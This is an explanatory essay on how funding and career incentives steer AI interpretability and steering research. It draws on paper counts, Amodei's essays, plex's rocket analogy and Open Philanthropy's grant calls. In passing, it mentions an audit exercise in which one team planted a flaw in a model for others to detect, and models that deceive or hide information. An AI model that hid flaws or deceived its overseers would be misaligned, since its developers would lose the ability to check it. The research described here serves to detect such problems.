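# How funding and career incentives shape interpretability and steering research

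## Interpretability, steering and the claim that incentives chose them

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs called neural networks. They turn text into numbers, pass the numbers through many layers of arithmetic and turn the result back into text. A training process adjusts billions of internal settings, called weights, until the outputs are good enough. Engineers do not write the rules the network follows, and nobody can tell why it gave a particular answer by looking at the weights.

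Interpretability research explains a trained model's behaviour, often by examining its internal computation. Steering research changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. Many researchers in both areas see their work as part of AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Some of their colleagues think the two areas have drawn more people and money than their promise for safety justifies, and blame companies, funders and employers for rewarding this work.

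### Reading a concept and adding one

To test whether a model registers that a film review is favourable, a researcher could run a thousand reviews through it, half of them favourable, and record the activations at one layer. She would then train a probe, a small classifier that detects a concept from a model's activations. The usual probe is p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the list of activations, training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the weighted sum into a probability between 0 and 1. A real layer has thousands of activations, but in a simplified example with only two, training might give w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. A review with h = (1.2, 0.4) then scores 1.5, which σ converts into a probability of about 0.82 that the review is favourable. A review with h = (0.1, 0.9) scores −1.2, which gives a probability of about 0.23.

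If the probe also does well on reviews it was not trained on, the activations contain information about whether a review is favourable. The model may not use that information, and steering is one way to find out. The researcher averages the activations over the favourable reviews, say (1.0, 0.3), and over the unfavourable ones, say (0.2, 0.9). Subtracting the second average from the first gives a steering vector, v = (0.8, −0.6), which she can add to the model's activations to push its behaviour in one direction. While the model writes about a film it would otherwise have panned, she adds twice the vector, which changes the activations h from (0.1, 0.9) to h + 2v = (1.7, −0.3). If the later layers depend on that direction, the review becomes warmer. The weights do not change, so she can remove the effect by no longer adding the vector. Too large a multiple tends to turn the text into gibberish.

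Mechanistic interpretability, a term that also refers to a community, is more ambitious because researchers try to reverse-engineer a model's internal mechanisms. Its best-known recent tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) also covers probes and steering, and discusses how the same knowledge might help people train and run models.

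Steering is part of controllability research, which is about making a model do what its developer or user asks. Most of that work happens in training. The most familiar method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer.

### Who pays

The author list of that review is a fair sample of who does the work. It includes staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build large models, and people from independent research organisations such as Apollo Research and FAR AI, and from Harvard, MIT and Northeastern University. They wrote it for Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic foundation. So companies pay for interpretability through salaries, foundations through grants and commissions, and universities through posts and doctoral places, often with the help of outside grants.

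Governments also fund research, mostly through research agencies, though their budgets look small beside the companies'. In 2021 the US federal government spent $1.5 billion on academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Those sums cover all AI research, so they indicate who has money to direct but not how much of it reaches interpretability.

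Venture investors, the newest funders, back start-ups such as Goodfire, which was founded to advance and apply interpretability. Goodfire's *Intentional design* describes ordinary training as an expensive lottery and proposes using interpretability to guide what a model learns, so that models come to share human values. An investor could read the same plan as a better way to build a product.

### The rocket analogy

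*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (plex, October 2024), a short post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the argument about AI safety takes place, sets out the suspicion about incentives through a comparison with the space race. At its peak, the space race took 4.4% of the US federal budget. Plex found that surprisingly high until a friend remarked that landing a rocket on a chosen part of the moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. The scientists, meanwhile, could tell themselves that they were taking part in a great scientific endeavour.

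The same reasoning then moves to AI in four steps.

1. Interpretability, together with what plex calls "obedience", increasingly dominates alignment research, the part of AI safety that tries to give AI systems the right goals. Obedience here corresponds roughly to controllability research.
2. Both help the companies that build the largest models. Someone who can see partway into a network can notice where it wastes effort, and has better tools for judging whether a change made it more able.
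3. The researchers believe a nobler story, that they are doing pure alignment work to save the world, when they may be building tools that companies will use for better products. On plex's view that brings dangerous systems closer.
4. People who want to prevent a catastrophe should therefore distrust the institutions around them. They should work out their own view somewhere commercial pressure has not shaped opinion, then reason backwards from how the world might be saved to what they should do.

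The post's evidence is thin, though stronger for obedience than for interpretability. On obedience, plex points out that ChatGPT could not have reached 100 million users so fast had it not been helpful. This is hard to dispute, because an assistant that ignores its user has no market. For interpretability, the post's one example is a sentence by the developers of Hyena. Hyena is a less compute-intensive substitute for attention, the step in language models whose computation grows with the square of the text's length. The developers wrote that simple designs, informed in part by tests from mechanistic interpretability, "may form the basis for efficient large models". They were describing a hope for future models and gave no example of a capability gain that depended on interpretability.

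A stronger sign that builders want the research comes from its defenders. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay by a Stanford researcher, responds to the complaint that the field only analyses models. It argues that the field's best techniques tend to be ones that can directly improve models. This supports plex's second step, at least as a description of interpretability researchers' aims. It counts against the third step, because the essay openly advertises the improvements that the story researchers tell is supposed to hide.

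Conference papers give some reason to doubt that interpretability "increasingly dominates" safety research. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten machine learning, language processing and AI ethics conferences by title and abstract. Work on interpretability and understanding fell from 55.9% of the safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. The number of interpretability papers still rose from about twenty to a little over four hundred, because safety papers grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of everything these conferences accepted. The 2020 share is shaky because it rests on only about 35 safety papers, but the figures fit a large topic in a broadening field better than they fit growing dominance. They don't quite refute plex, who had in mind the narrower group of people who worry about catastrophe, many of whom publish on forums instead of at conferences.

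Much of the disagreement is about how promising interpretability is, which counting cannot settle. In a footnote to *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, plex expects that superhuman AI agents coherently pursuing their own goals will defeat today's methods all at once. Plex allows that interpretability might help with weaker systems that then do alignment research for people, but thinks the effort going into it is out of proportion to that hope. Anyone who accepts this has to explain why so many clever people are working on the wrong thing, and incentives are the obvious candidate.

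People who rate the field more highly have much less to explain. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the clearest example. He argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that nobody can stop AI progress but people can still choose the order in which things arrive: "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." On that view, it is no problem if understanding a model also makes it a better product. There is no particular reason to doubt his sincerity, but it does not explain why the budget exists, because he also runs a company that pays for the research and stands to gain from it.

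### Demand, supply and tractability

*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* focuses on what companies want, but near the end plex adds that training programmes prepare people for jobs with large salaries and prestige, and notes in a footnote that humans copy those who visibly do well. In a later reflection on the post, plex mostly stood by the main claim but granted that commenters had found other reasons why interpretability is popular, namely that it trains people for ordinary machine learning jobs and that companies find it easy to evaluate because it resembles what they already do well.

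These are different causes, and they call for different remedies. One can sort them by who does the choosing.

Companies hire for research that they can use or that makes them look responsible, so their demand shapes which topics grow. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes selective funding, in which an industry supports sincere researchers whose work already suits it. The field shifts toward the industry's interests even though no researcher has to change their beliefs. If demand is the main cause, independent money for other topics should change the balance.

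Researchers choose topics that help their careers. A young scientist who has spent a year on interpretability has trained networks, written experimental code and probably published something that a machine learning employer will recognise. Philosophical or purely mathematical work on the goals of future agents provides far fewer of the skills, contacts and credentials that improve later prospects. A funder who offered grants for such work might find few applicants, because researchers also have to consider their careers after the grant ends.

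Tractability may explain why researchers choose interpretability and steering, since some problems give faster results than others. A student can train a probe on a small, freely available model in an afternoon and see the same day whether it works. There is no such experiment for how to make a system far more intelligent than its makers keep a promise. A researcher with a guaranteed income and no interest in industry might still choose the probe. Silva found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, as one would expect if people drift towards problems that a computer can score. But the figure covers all safety topics, and companies like such scores too, so incentives could also explain it. If tractability is the main cause, neither grants nor jobs will help much until somebody finds a way to get results on the harder problems.

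The three explanations part company on several observable points.

| Explanation | When money arrives | Topic mix in companies and non-profits | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Before the growth in people and papers | Companies lean further towards interpretability and controllability | Rapid growth in work that no payer can use |
| Supply | Well-paid jobs come first; research grants need not | Much the same, with junior researchers leaning furthest | People with secure posts crowd in just as eagerly |
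| Tractability | After a method has begun to work | Much the same at every career stage | Growth carries on for years after the methods disappoint |

Timing looks like the cleanest test, and it may be feasible. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a LessWrong post that assembles 323 dated events across 18 research directions from 2005 to June 2026, reports that money and research attention rarely align and that one tends to follow the other by years. Gaps that long should be visible even when individual dates are rough.

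When papers come before grants, the reason for the funding is hard to settle. Funders may be rewarding a method that works, as the tractability explanation suggests. Or they may be selecting the few lines of research that suit them and helping those grow, in which case demand still shapes the field, but at a later stage. Researchers can also start on a topic before it is funded because they expect the money to follow. A topic's early growth and later expansion should therefore be dated separately, and it helps to know what happened to promising rival topics that drew no funding.

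Comparing companies with non-profits is also an imperfect test of how demand affects research. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reports that corporate AI research tends towards work done before a model's release, such as alignment and testing, and pays less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. Demand predicts a difference in that direction, although interpretability is only one part of alignment. Finding no difference would be weak evidence against an effect of demand. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected AI risks, suggests that academia is largely "tailing" industry, examining and improving whatever companies release. If so, strong demand would shape university work too, and the two mixes of research would look alike. This is only a reason for caution about the test, because the suggestion comes from a list of factors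 that the paper describes as heavily dependent on its authors' perception.

Funders are also less separate than their labels suggest. When employees of Anthropic and Google DeepMind help write a foundation's list of open problems, as they did for Sharkey and colleagues, a later match between that foundation's grants and the companies' interests would not show who had influenced whom. The data are also rough. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, one of the widest surveys of who works on what, is based on about two hours of work per entry.

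Better evidence comes from topics for which the explanations lead to opposite predictions. Some interpretability researchers take apart tiny networks that do a single arithmetic task. This work is quick, looks good to machine learning employers and has no use in any product. Its popularity would be evidence for the supply or tractability explanations and against the simple form of the demand explanation. RLHF is evidence in the other direction, because it needed large teams of human raters before it gave results at scale, and companies paid for them.

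## What AI companies gain from interpretability and steering research

RLHF turned language models into assistants that people would pay for, so companies had a clear reason to hire human raters. The benefit they get from interpretability is less obvious, and their published papers are a reasonable place to start looking for it.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI released between January 2022 and July 2024. Each paper appeared on one of the companies' websites or had a first author who listed one of them as an affiliation, and each concerned building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or help people do large-scale harm. Delaney and colleagues read the titles and abstracts, put each paper into the one category that fitted it best, and used a language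 model to check the sorting.

| Category | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback (RLHF and its successors) | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness (reliable behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations (tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies) | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
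| Safety by design (alternatives to today's training methods) | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms (simple models that researchers build to misbehave) | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% |

Human feedback and mechanistic interpretability account for 50 of the 80 papers, or 62.5%. Robustness and safety evaluations bring the total to 69, leaving 11 papers for the other seven categories. An even split would put about seven papers in each category. Interpretability has about two and a half times that number, and human feedback has more than four times. The sum of each category's squared share, a measure economists use for market concentration, is about 0.24. It would be 0.25 for four equal categories and 0.09 for eleven.

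These figures depend on where one draws the boundaries, and they miss work that never became a paper. Companies may want to keep results from competitors, or may not bother to write them up. Delaney and colleagues think this varies by topic, because publishing a defence against attacks on a model can help the attackers, whereas mechanistic interpretability is relatively unproblematic to publish. Interpretability's 24% of the papers therefore probably overstates its share of the work. The count also leaves out informal posts, such as OpenAI's team updates on the Alignment Research Blog.

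The count of zero for multi-agent safety is slightly too low. Google DeepMind's game theory and multi-agent research team developed Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation among AI agents. The count left out work like this because, for instance, the title lacked the right keywords or the first author worked elsewhere.

The table has no row for steering and puts each paper in only one category, so it cannot show how much steering research the companies do. Under honest AI, Delaney and colleagues discuss a form of steering in which researchers strengthen a model's honest internal representations and suppress dishonest ones. Under mechanistic interpretability, they describe an experiment that changed a model's behaviour by turning individual features up or down.

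### Reputation, regulation and usefulness

Published papers give a partial picture, so Delaney and colleagues also considered how each topic could benefit a company's reputation, its ability to comply with regulation, and the usefulness of its products. They made reasoned judgements but did not score the topics, so their assessments can support only a rough ranking.

A reputation for safety helps a company attract staff and customers. Customers notice when a chatbot insults someone, which RLHF makes less likely, but few will notice progress in mechanistic interpretability. Technical recruits will notice it, and Delaney and colleagues expect impressive interpretability work to help with hiring.

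Companies can also gain credit from outside assessors by describing their interpretability research. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores AI companies on promises they made to the US government. Anthropic got a tick for advancing safety research because it had described its research directions, including mechanistic interpretability. The tick did not depend on whether the research worked.

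Human feedback already helps companies comply with rules on what a chatbot may say, because it makes hate speech and criminal advice less likely. Regulation could either encourage or discourage companies from working on interpretability. Several jurisdictions are considering rules that would require explanations for certain AI decisions. Governments might also restrict what information a system uses internally. Delaney and colleagues imagine a rule that driverless cars must not consider pedestrians' demographics when modelling a crash. A company that could prove compliance with such rules would have an advantage over its rivals. But governments may be slower to impose rules that nobody can meet, so a company that makes progress on interpretability might hasten rules that burden it.

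Training on human feedback and interpretability differ most in usefulness. A model trained on human feedback interprets a request sensibly instead of just predicting the next text, so users benefit immediately. Interpretability might speed up the science of deep learning and so make better systems easier to design, but Delaney and colleagues concede that nobody knows which capabilities this would unlock. They cite the Hyena paper as an example, which plex also used in the rocket analogy. Two arguments for the commercial value of interpretability therefore depend on one research team's hope for future models.

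Human feedback has a stronger commercial case than interpretability, mainly because a company can test whether users prefer the new model to the old one, and it owns the improved model. A published discovery about how models represent concepts may not suggest an improvement, and competitors can read it too. If companies chose research topics for profit alone, interpretability would probably also rank below robustness, since Delaney and colleagues expect robustness to be key to selling AI for higher-stakes uses.

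Not every human feedback paper is commercial. The category includes debate, in which two AI systems argue and a human judges, so that people can supervise systems on questions they could not answer alone. In 2024, debate was far from ready for use in products, and Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on techniques that pay off sooner.

### Anthropic and its founders

If interpretability is a weak commercial bet, its second place in the table needs another explanation. Delaney and colleagues suggest that it may reflect the values and history of Anthropic, which they say produced 12 of the 17 papers in the category. Their table lists 19 papers, and 17 may be the total from before September 2024, when they corrected the report because faulty code had excluded relevant papers. Anthropic produced most of the papers with either total. Its share is 71% if the total is 17, and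 between 63% and 74% if it is 19, depending on how many of the two extra papers are Anthropic's.

Without Anthropic's 12 papers, interpretability would fall from second place to fourth, behind robustness and safety evaluations, though a fair comparison would also remove Anthropic's papers from the other categories. The three companies sell similar products to similar customers and face similar laws, so a general business incentive should have affected all of them. When one company dominates a topic, the people who run that company are probably a large part of the reason.

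The history of the field supports this. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei describes how Chris Olah began mechanistic interpretability at Google, continued it at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic, where the founders made it central to the company's direction. The research moved with Olah, though Google and OpenAI also paid for it while he was there.

Delaney and colleagues left the values of founders and staff out of their analysis of incentives. They thought it was unclear how concern about catastrophe would affect the choice of research topics, and they expected profit to matter more as the stakes grew. Reducing large-scale risks was an important motive for founding all three companies, so a general concern with safety cannot explain why one of them wrote most of the interpretability papers. A co-founder's interest in interpretability can explain the difference.

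In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in early 2025, the interviewer suggested that a cynic would call Anthropic's mission marketing. Amodei's first example in reply was mechanistic interpretability, which he said had "no commercial value" for roughly the first four years. He said Anthropic kept a team on it throughout and published all of its work so that others could benefit. The papers that Delaney and colleagues counted date from within those four years.

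He was defending his company, so he had a reason to play down the returns. Help with hiring is also a commercial benefit, even if nobody buys the research. But his narrower claim, that interpretability earned nothing as a product, fits the 2024 analysis, which found only indirect and uncertain gains.

### The commercial case in Amodei's essay

*The Urgency of Interpretability* appeared in April 2025, soon after that interview, and its main argument is about safety. Amodei wants the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI that would reveal whether a model tends to lie, seek power or give in to users who try to trick it. Developers would scan a model, fix the problems they found and scan it again. He writes that Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but he worries that AI systems will become enormously capable before such a scan is ready.

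As evidence of progress, he describes an exercise in which one team deliberately put a flaw into a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. He acknowledges that much remains to be done. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized commercial model, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so those features covered perhaps 3% of them. Anthropic also steered a model by amplifying its representation of the Golden Gate Bridge until it brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations, which was a memorable demonstration but had no obvious commercial use.

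Amodei gives commercial reasons for interpretability alongside the safety argument. Banks and operators of safety-critical systems avoid AI in many applications because they cannot set firm limits on its errors. The law also prevents some uses, and Amodei's example is mortgage lending, where lenders must be able to explain their decisions. He says Anthropic will try to apply interpretability commercially to gain a "unique advantage", especially in industries that value explanations. He adds that competitors who don't want this should invest more in interpretability themselves.

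In the mortgage example, such a product would have to show whether the stated reason for turning down an applicant produced the decision, since a language model can always write a plausible reason. A probe for the applicant's income could not establish this, just as the film-review probe could not, but steering might. If changing the model's internal representation of income changes the decision, and changing its representation of the applicant's ethnicity does not, the lender has some evidence to give a regulator. The essay names no lender that has bought such a product.

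It is hard to say how seriously to take the promised advantage. Amodei wants rival companies to do more interpretability research for the sake of safety, and telling them that they will otherwise lose business is a sensible way to persuade them. He had reason to emphasize the commercial value in the essay and to play it down when the interviewer raised the cynic's view. The two statements are compatible if the research had no market at first and the prospect of one appeared later.

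He opposes any law that would make companies scan their models, because the methods are too immature for anyone to know what such a law should require. He favours a rule that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release, partly because disclosure would make clear who is behaving more responsibly. A company that leads in interpretability would compare well with its competitors under such a rule.

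By January 2026, the commercial benefits of a reputation for safety were easier to see, though Amodei still described safety work as a cost. Anthropic publishes a system card, a long document on risks, with each model. In a passage quoted in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, he writes that the company could have put the effort these take into "maximal commercial advantage". Fortune (2026), reporting on his essay, noted that Anthropic's focus on safety had helped it win business from large companies. Both can be true, since a document that takes months of staff time may also reassure a cautious buyer. Neither source separates the contribution of interpretability from that of Anthropic's other safety work.

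### What changed after 2024

The companies have continued to publish since Delaney and colleagues stopped counting, and a wider count runs to March 2025. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, started with 9,439 papers on generative AI from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and six American universities. They used keywords and then a language model to select 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which a language model sorted into eight categories. They split credit for joint papers by author, so a company with two of a paper's four authors got credit for half the paper. They reused some of the earlier study's data for Anthropic and OpenAI.

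Strauss and colleagues found that companies were increasingly concentrating on testing and on alignment, a category in which they include RLHF. Testing seems to have grown the most since the 2024 count, in which safety evaluations made up only 11% of papers. Some of that growth is due to a broader definition, because Strauss and colleagues also count ordinary performance tests. They do not list interpretability among the areas where company work was growing. Work on the safety of AI agents remained scarce, as it was in 2024, despite the boom in agent products.

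Google DeepMind published much less research in 2024 than in 2023. Strauss and colleagues suggest that the company may be holding papers back for competitive reasons, and that it has moved from pure research towards building products. If companies publish less, it will be harder to tell from later paper counts what they work on.

Commercial pressure may also affect which findings a company is willing to publish. According to Strauss and colleagues, companies have economic and reputational reasons to withhold research on the harms their products cause. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with high-risk uses or problems such as medical advice, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6% of the universities' papers. The difference is small, but the companies have far better data on what happens when people use their models.

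Interpretability research seldom embarrasses a company in that way. A paper about how a model represents the concept of deception describes the model's internals, whereas a paper about teenagers growing attached to a chatbot could turn up in a lawsuit. Strauss and colleagues criticise Anthropic for promoting its interpretability work while documenting the use of its models for fraud and malware, without a matching increase in research on post-release safeguards. Delaney and colleagues make a similar point about model organisms, a category that had one paper. A company that demonstrates how its own systems could deceive people may find it harder to deny negligence later.

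Strauss and colleagues blame a philosophy of existential risk as well as money. This philosophy treats the model itself as the danger and gives priority to unlikely but catastrophic outcomes. They think it shaped company research and then spread to universities. Delaney and colleagues set aside a similar explanation based on founders' values. Companies' generative AI papers averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for universities' papers, so the interests of a few founders could influence many researchers who never worked for them.

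Conference papers show a similar move towards testing and defence. Silva found that work on robustness, defence, limiting dangerous capabilities and threat modelling rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, while the share on interpretability fell. Much of that growth came as companies released chat models that users could attack, as we would expect if company demand matters. The growth is weaker evidence that this demand favours interpretability.

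The same data suggest that nobody else filled the gap in theoretical research that companies left. Agent foundations, the attempt to define ideas such as agency and optimisation rigorously, fell from 17.6% of safety papers to 0.6%. Because the total number of safety papers grew so much, the number on agent foundations probably stayed between six and eight.

### Does company safety work exist because it sells?

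In a discussion of plex's rocket analogy, one safety researcher agreed that commercial incentives explain a large share of the safety work at AI companies, and thought that such work does little to reduce the risk of AI systems taking over. But the researcher doubted that commercial promise brings mechanistic interpretability much extra funding, and guessed that direct commercial value accounts for less than half the funding of safety staff who focus on preventing a takeover. The researcher based this guess on personal experience and gave no supporting argument.

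The same researcher thought the indirect benefits were more plausible. A safety team pleases employees who worry about AI and the community from which the company recruits. It can also help the company comply with regulation or avoid some of it. These benefits resemble the reputation and regulation incentives that Delaney and colleagues describe.

Another participant said that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major counterfactual contribution to capabilities. In this participant's view, a company's choice of research often depends on chance factors, such as what appeals to its leaders and whether a good researcher is available and interested. The participant said interpretability appeals to leaders far more than abstract theory about future AI, but far less than RLHF, and thought its popularity came mostly from its tractability, since it offers well-defined projects with quick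 feedback.

Others replied that the benefits could be real but hard to trace. Olah's work changed the way many engineers think about neural networks, so it may have improved decisions that nobody would credit to him, much as a good textbook does. The sceptic answered that this would weaken the case for incentives, because companies tend to underinvest in benefits that are widely spread and hard to attribute. Another reply was that leaders of successful companies often spend for years on things with no immediate return, so following incentives need not be short-sighted.

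That last reply makes Anthropic's case hard to interpret. Four years of research without revenue, followed by a bid for a "unique advantage", could equally be a long-term commercial investment or a sincere safety programme that turned out to have a market. The spending would look the same either way, and Amodei's statements about his motives do little to settle the question.

In a separate exchange about what safety teams are for, one critic wrote that their main task at most companies was to frighten the public less and to make models disobey less often. Another participant replied that this was very false of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and fairly false of OpenAI, and that a team's effect depends on how well it finds safety measures the company will not resist. Some of these measures are in the company's own interest, such as preventing its model from helping a bioterrorist.

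*What just happened?*, an essay on the history of the field, makes the harsher claim that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic twisted the idea of alignment research towards boosting capabilities. The writer is not confident that faster progress has been bad for the world, but argues that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals should not be trusted with great power. If this history is right, counting safety papers cannot settle the dispute, because the companies have changed what counts as one. Delaney and colleagues themselves accept that there is no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research.

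Part of the disagreement is over what counts as work that sells. There is strong evidence that RLHF improves products but little that interpretability does. Interpretability probably improves a company's standing with recruits, customers and governments, but so does most visible safety research. The incentive to look safer than rivals is also limited, because a company can lower its standards and keep its advantage if its rivals lower theirs too. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reported that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic ranked first with only a C+.

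Companies now expect to make money from interpretability, so their teams' current work would be better evidence of their motives. A move towards tools that explain decisions to lenders and other regulated customers would suggest that profit has become the main motive. Continued spending on tests for deception in the company's own models, even when those tests delay a release, would suggest that safety still comes first.

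## How grants from foundations and governments set topics

Foundations do not sell AI models, so they can fund safety research that companies have little reason to support. They influence researchers partly through requests for proposals, which are public calls that name the topics a funder wants to pay for. Researchers can then see which of their ideas have a chance of being funded and change their plans accordingly.

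The largest funder of AI safety research is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months for technical research on AI safety, with substantially more available if the applications were good enough. The funder expected typical grants to run from $50,000 to $5 million. Grants could pay for anything from a researcher's computing bills to a new institute.

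Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas for grant applicants. It starred its eight favourites and put a dagger beside three for which it would set a high bar. Projects outside the list could still get funding, but those on it had priority. It advised applicants considering several areas to avoid the three with daggers and ideally choose a starred one.

Eight of the areas concern interpretability or steering. In the table, "white-box" methods use a model's weights or activations, while "black-box" methods use only its inputs and outputs.

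| Area | Mark | What Open Philanthropy wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Applications of white-box techniques, including steering | Star | Practical tasks on which these techniques beat the best black-box methods |
| White-box estimation of rare misbehaviour | Star | Ways to estimate the chance of an output too rare to find by sampling |
| Activation monitoring | None | Probes that catch harmful behaviour while a model runs |
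| Finding feature representations | None | Methods that go beyond sparse autoencoders |
| Toy models for interpretability | None | Tiny networks that reveal something about large ones |
| Interpretability benchmarks | None | Standard tasks for comparing methods |
| Externalizing reasoning | None | Small models that do more of their reasoning in readable text |
| More transparent architectures | Dagger | New model designs that are easier to understand |

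Seven of the areas on the list, a third of the total, were interpretability topics grouped under model transparency. Only one of the seven had a star, compared with four of the five areas in adversarial machine learning, where one team tries to make a model misbehave and another tries to prevent it. The other two daggers went to conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, including research on the nature of agency, and to entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. Critics of interpretability tend to think the field neglects this kind of work. The stars and daggers therefore favoured experiments on existing models over theory, but did little to favour interpretability over other experiments.

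### How an applicant rewrites a project

Suppose a researcher has found a steering vector that makes a model more truthful and wants a year's salary to refine it. She has to apply under the starred area, applications of white-box techniques. Although she works with activations, Open Philanthropy (2025) excluded steering from the activation monitoring area in its detailed guide.

Open Philanthropy insisted that researchers compare a steering vector with the strongest alternatives, such as prompting (instructing the model in words) and fine-tuning (training it further on chosen examples). It did so because an earlier study had used sparse autoencoder features to steer a model away from bias, and careful prompting had worked just as well. A researcher therefore needs a fixed dataset that every method may use, a budget for the rival methods, and preferably a task on which prompting fails. Open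 Philanthropy's guide suggested some candidates, including models that keep hiding information when asked about it directly.

Applicants to one funder began with a 300-word expression of interest. The funder aimed to reply within two weeks and asked some applicants to revise and resubmit. It might also ask them to connect their projects to the dangers it had in mind, such as an AI system that develops goals its developers never intended. Through this process, a plan to improve one steering vector could become a study of when steering works better than prompting.

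The new project is probably better. Her original plan could have produced a string of successful demonstrations without showing that anyone should use the method. Here Open Philanthropy corrected for an incentive to produce impressive results, and it did something similar in other areas. It required researchers who wanted to make models reason more in readable text to go further than companies already had reason to. It was also less likely to fund small adjustments to sparse autoencoders than substantially different methods, because it wanted to avoid concentrating on a small part of the field.

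Open Philanthropy was willing to consider proposals on the nature of agency, but it preferred projects with links to experiments and encouraged anyone with a second idea in another category to submit that one. A researcher who studies agency might have turned to the theory of how training shapes what networks learn, an unmarked area in which applicants had to check their claims on real networks. The funder would then have changed her topic without rejecting her.

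### Why the daggers went where they did

Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for marking agency research and transparent architectures with daggers. It thought both topics had long had an intellectual appeal out of proportion to their tractability, and that its staff might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. It also acknowledged that the whole list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and did not rank topics by importance.

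The first reason is the tractability explanation for interpretability's popularity, applied by a funder instead of a researcher. The second depends on whom the funder has hired. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a 2026 description of a fellowship with the grantmaking team, gives the backgrounds of two programme officers. Max Nadeau previously researched robustness and interpretability. Jake Mendel came from Apollo Research, and the 2025 guide cites his earlier work on interpretability.

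The 2025 documents read more like the work of people who know the weaknesses of their old field, though such a background could also make reviewers generous to it. Open Philanthropy wrote that few interpretability methods had outperformed black-box ones and that probes had not yet proved useful for realistic oversight. It still starred the practical uses of white-box techniques, partly because trying to achieve real goals would show which methods worked. Familiarity may therefore have affected which topics were considered fairly more than how the funder judged interpretability. Hiring reviewers with a background in theory would address that more directly than enlarging the budget.

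Fellows may draft a section of a future request for proposals, which usually takes a long literature review and many conversations with outside experts. This makes it hard to include a topic with no literature and few experts.

### The 2021 call and the grants that followed

Open Philanthropy's earlier call, which Beckstead and Bergal ran in 2021, covered only four research directions: measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and truthful and honest AI. Researchers could request up to $1 million for projects of up to two years. Open Philanthropy published a draft of the call for comment, but warned that it was "unlikely to add or remove research directions at this stage".

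Chris Olah, who had co-founded Anthropic earlier that year, wrote the text of *Interpretability* (2021), which Bergal and Beckstead published under their own names so that he would not have to answer comments. He expected most of the work to resemble Circuits, his own line of research, which explains how connected neurons in an image classifier detect things such as curves or cars. He wanted proposals to turn a network's weights into algorithms that people can understand. He preferred a rigorous account of a small part to a loose account of the whole, and wanted methods that do not assume in advance what the network computes.

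Olah's long-term goal was to reverse-engineer an entire modern network. At the time, the closest anyone had come was InceptionV1, an image classifier in which researchers had explained about 30% of the neurons. The largest circuit they had worked out had around 50,000 parameters, many orders of magnitude fewer than a language model has. Olah openly presented these limits as research problems. He also recommended that newcomers study individual features and circuits, a low-risk choice because a newcomer could reliably find something new and get a fairly interesting result.

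In 2021, Olah, a founder of an AI company, set the terms on which a foundation would pay for interpretability research, four years before Amodei presented interpretability as a commercial advantage. Funders often ask leading researchers to define a topic, and few people knew interpretability better. Company interests may not have influenced what Olah wrote, but companies and foundations already overlapped.

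The resulting grants give no sign that the funder favoured interpretability. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists a total of $16,604,737, dated April 2022. Of the 24 recipients it names, six worked on interpretability, seven on human feedback and eight on truthful and honest AI. All six interpretability researchers were at universities, including David Bau at Northeastern and Yonatan Belinkov at the Technion in Israel.

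Open Philanthropy went on to support individual researchers and their groups:

- Open Philanthropy recommended $2,642,273 over four years to EleutherAI, a non-profit known for its openly available language models. The money, about $660,000 a year, was for Nora Belrose to study interpretability and hire other researchers.
- Open Philanthropy gave Bau's work on interpreting language models another $562,128 over two years.
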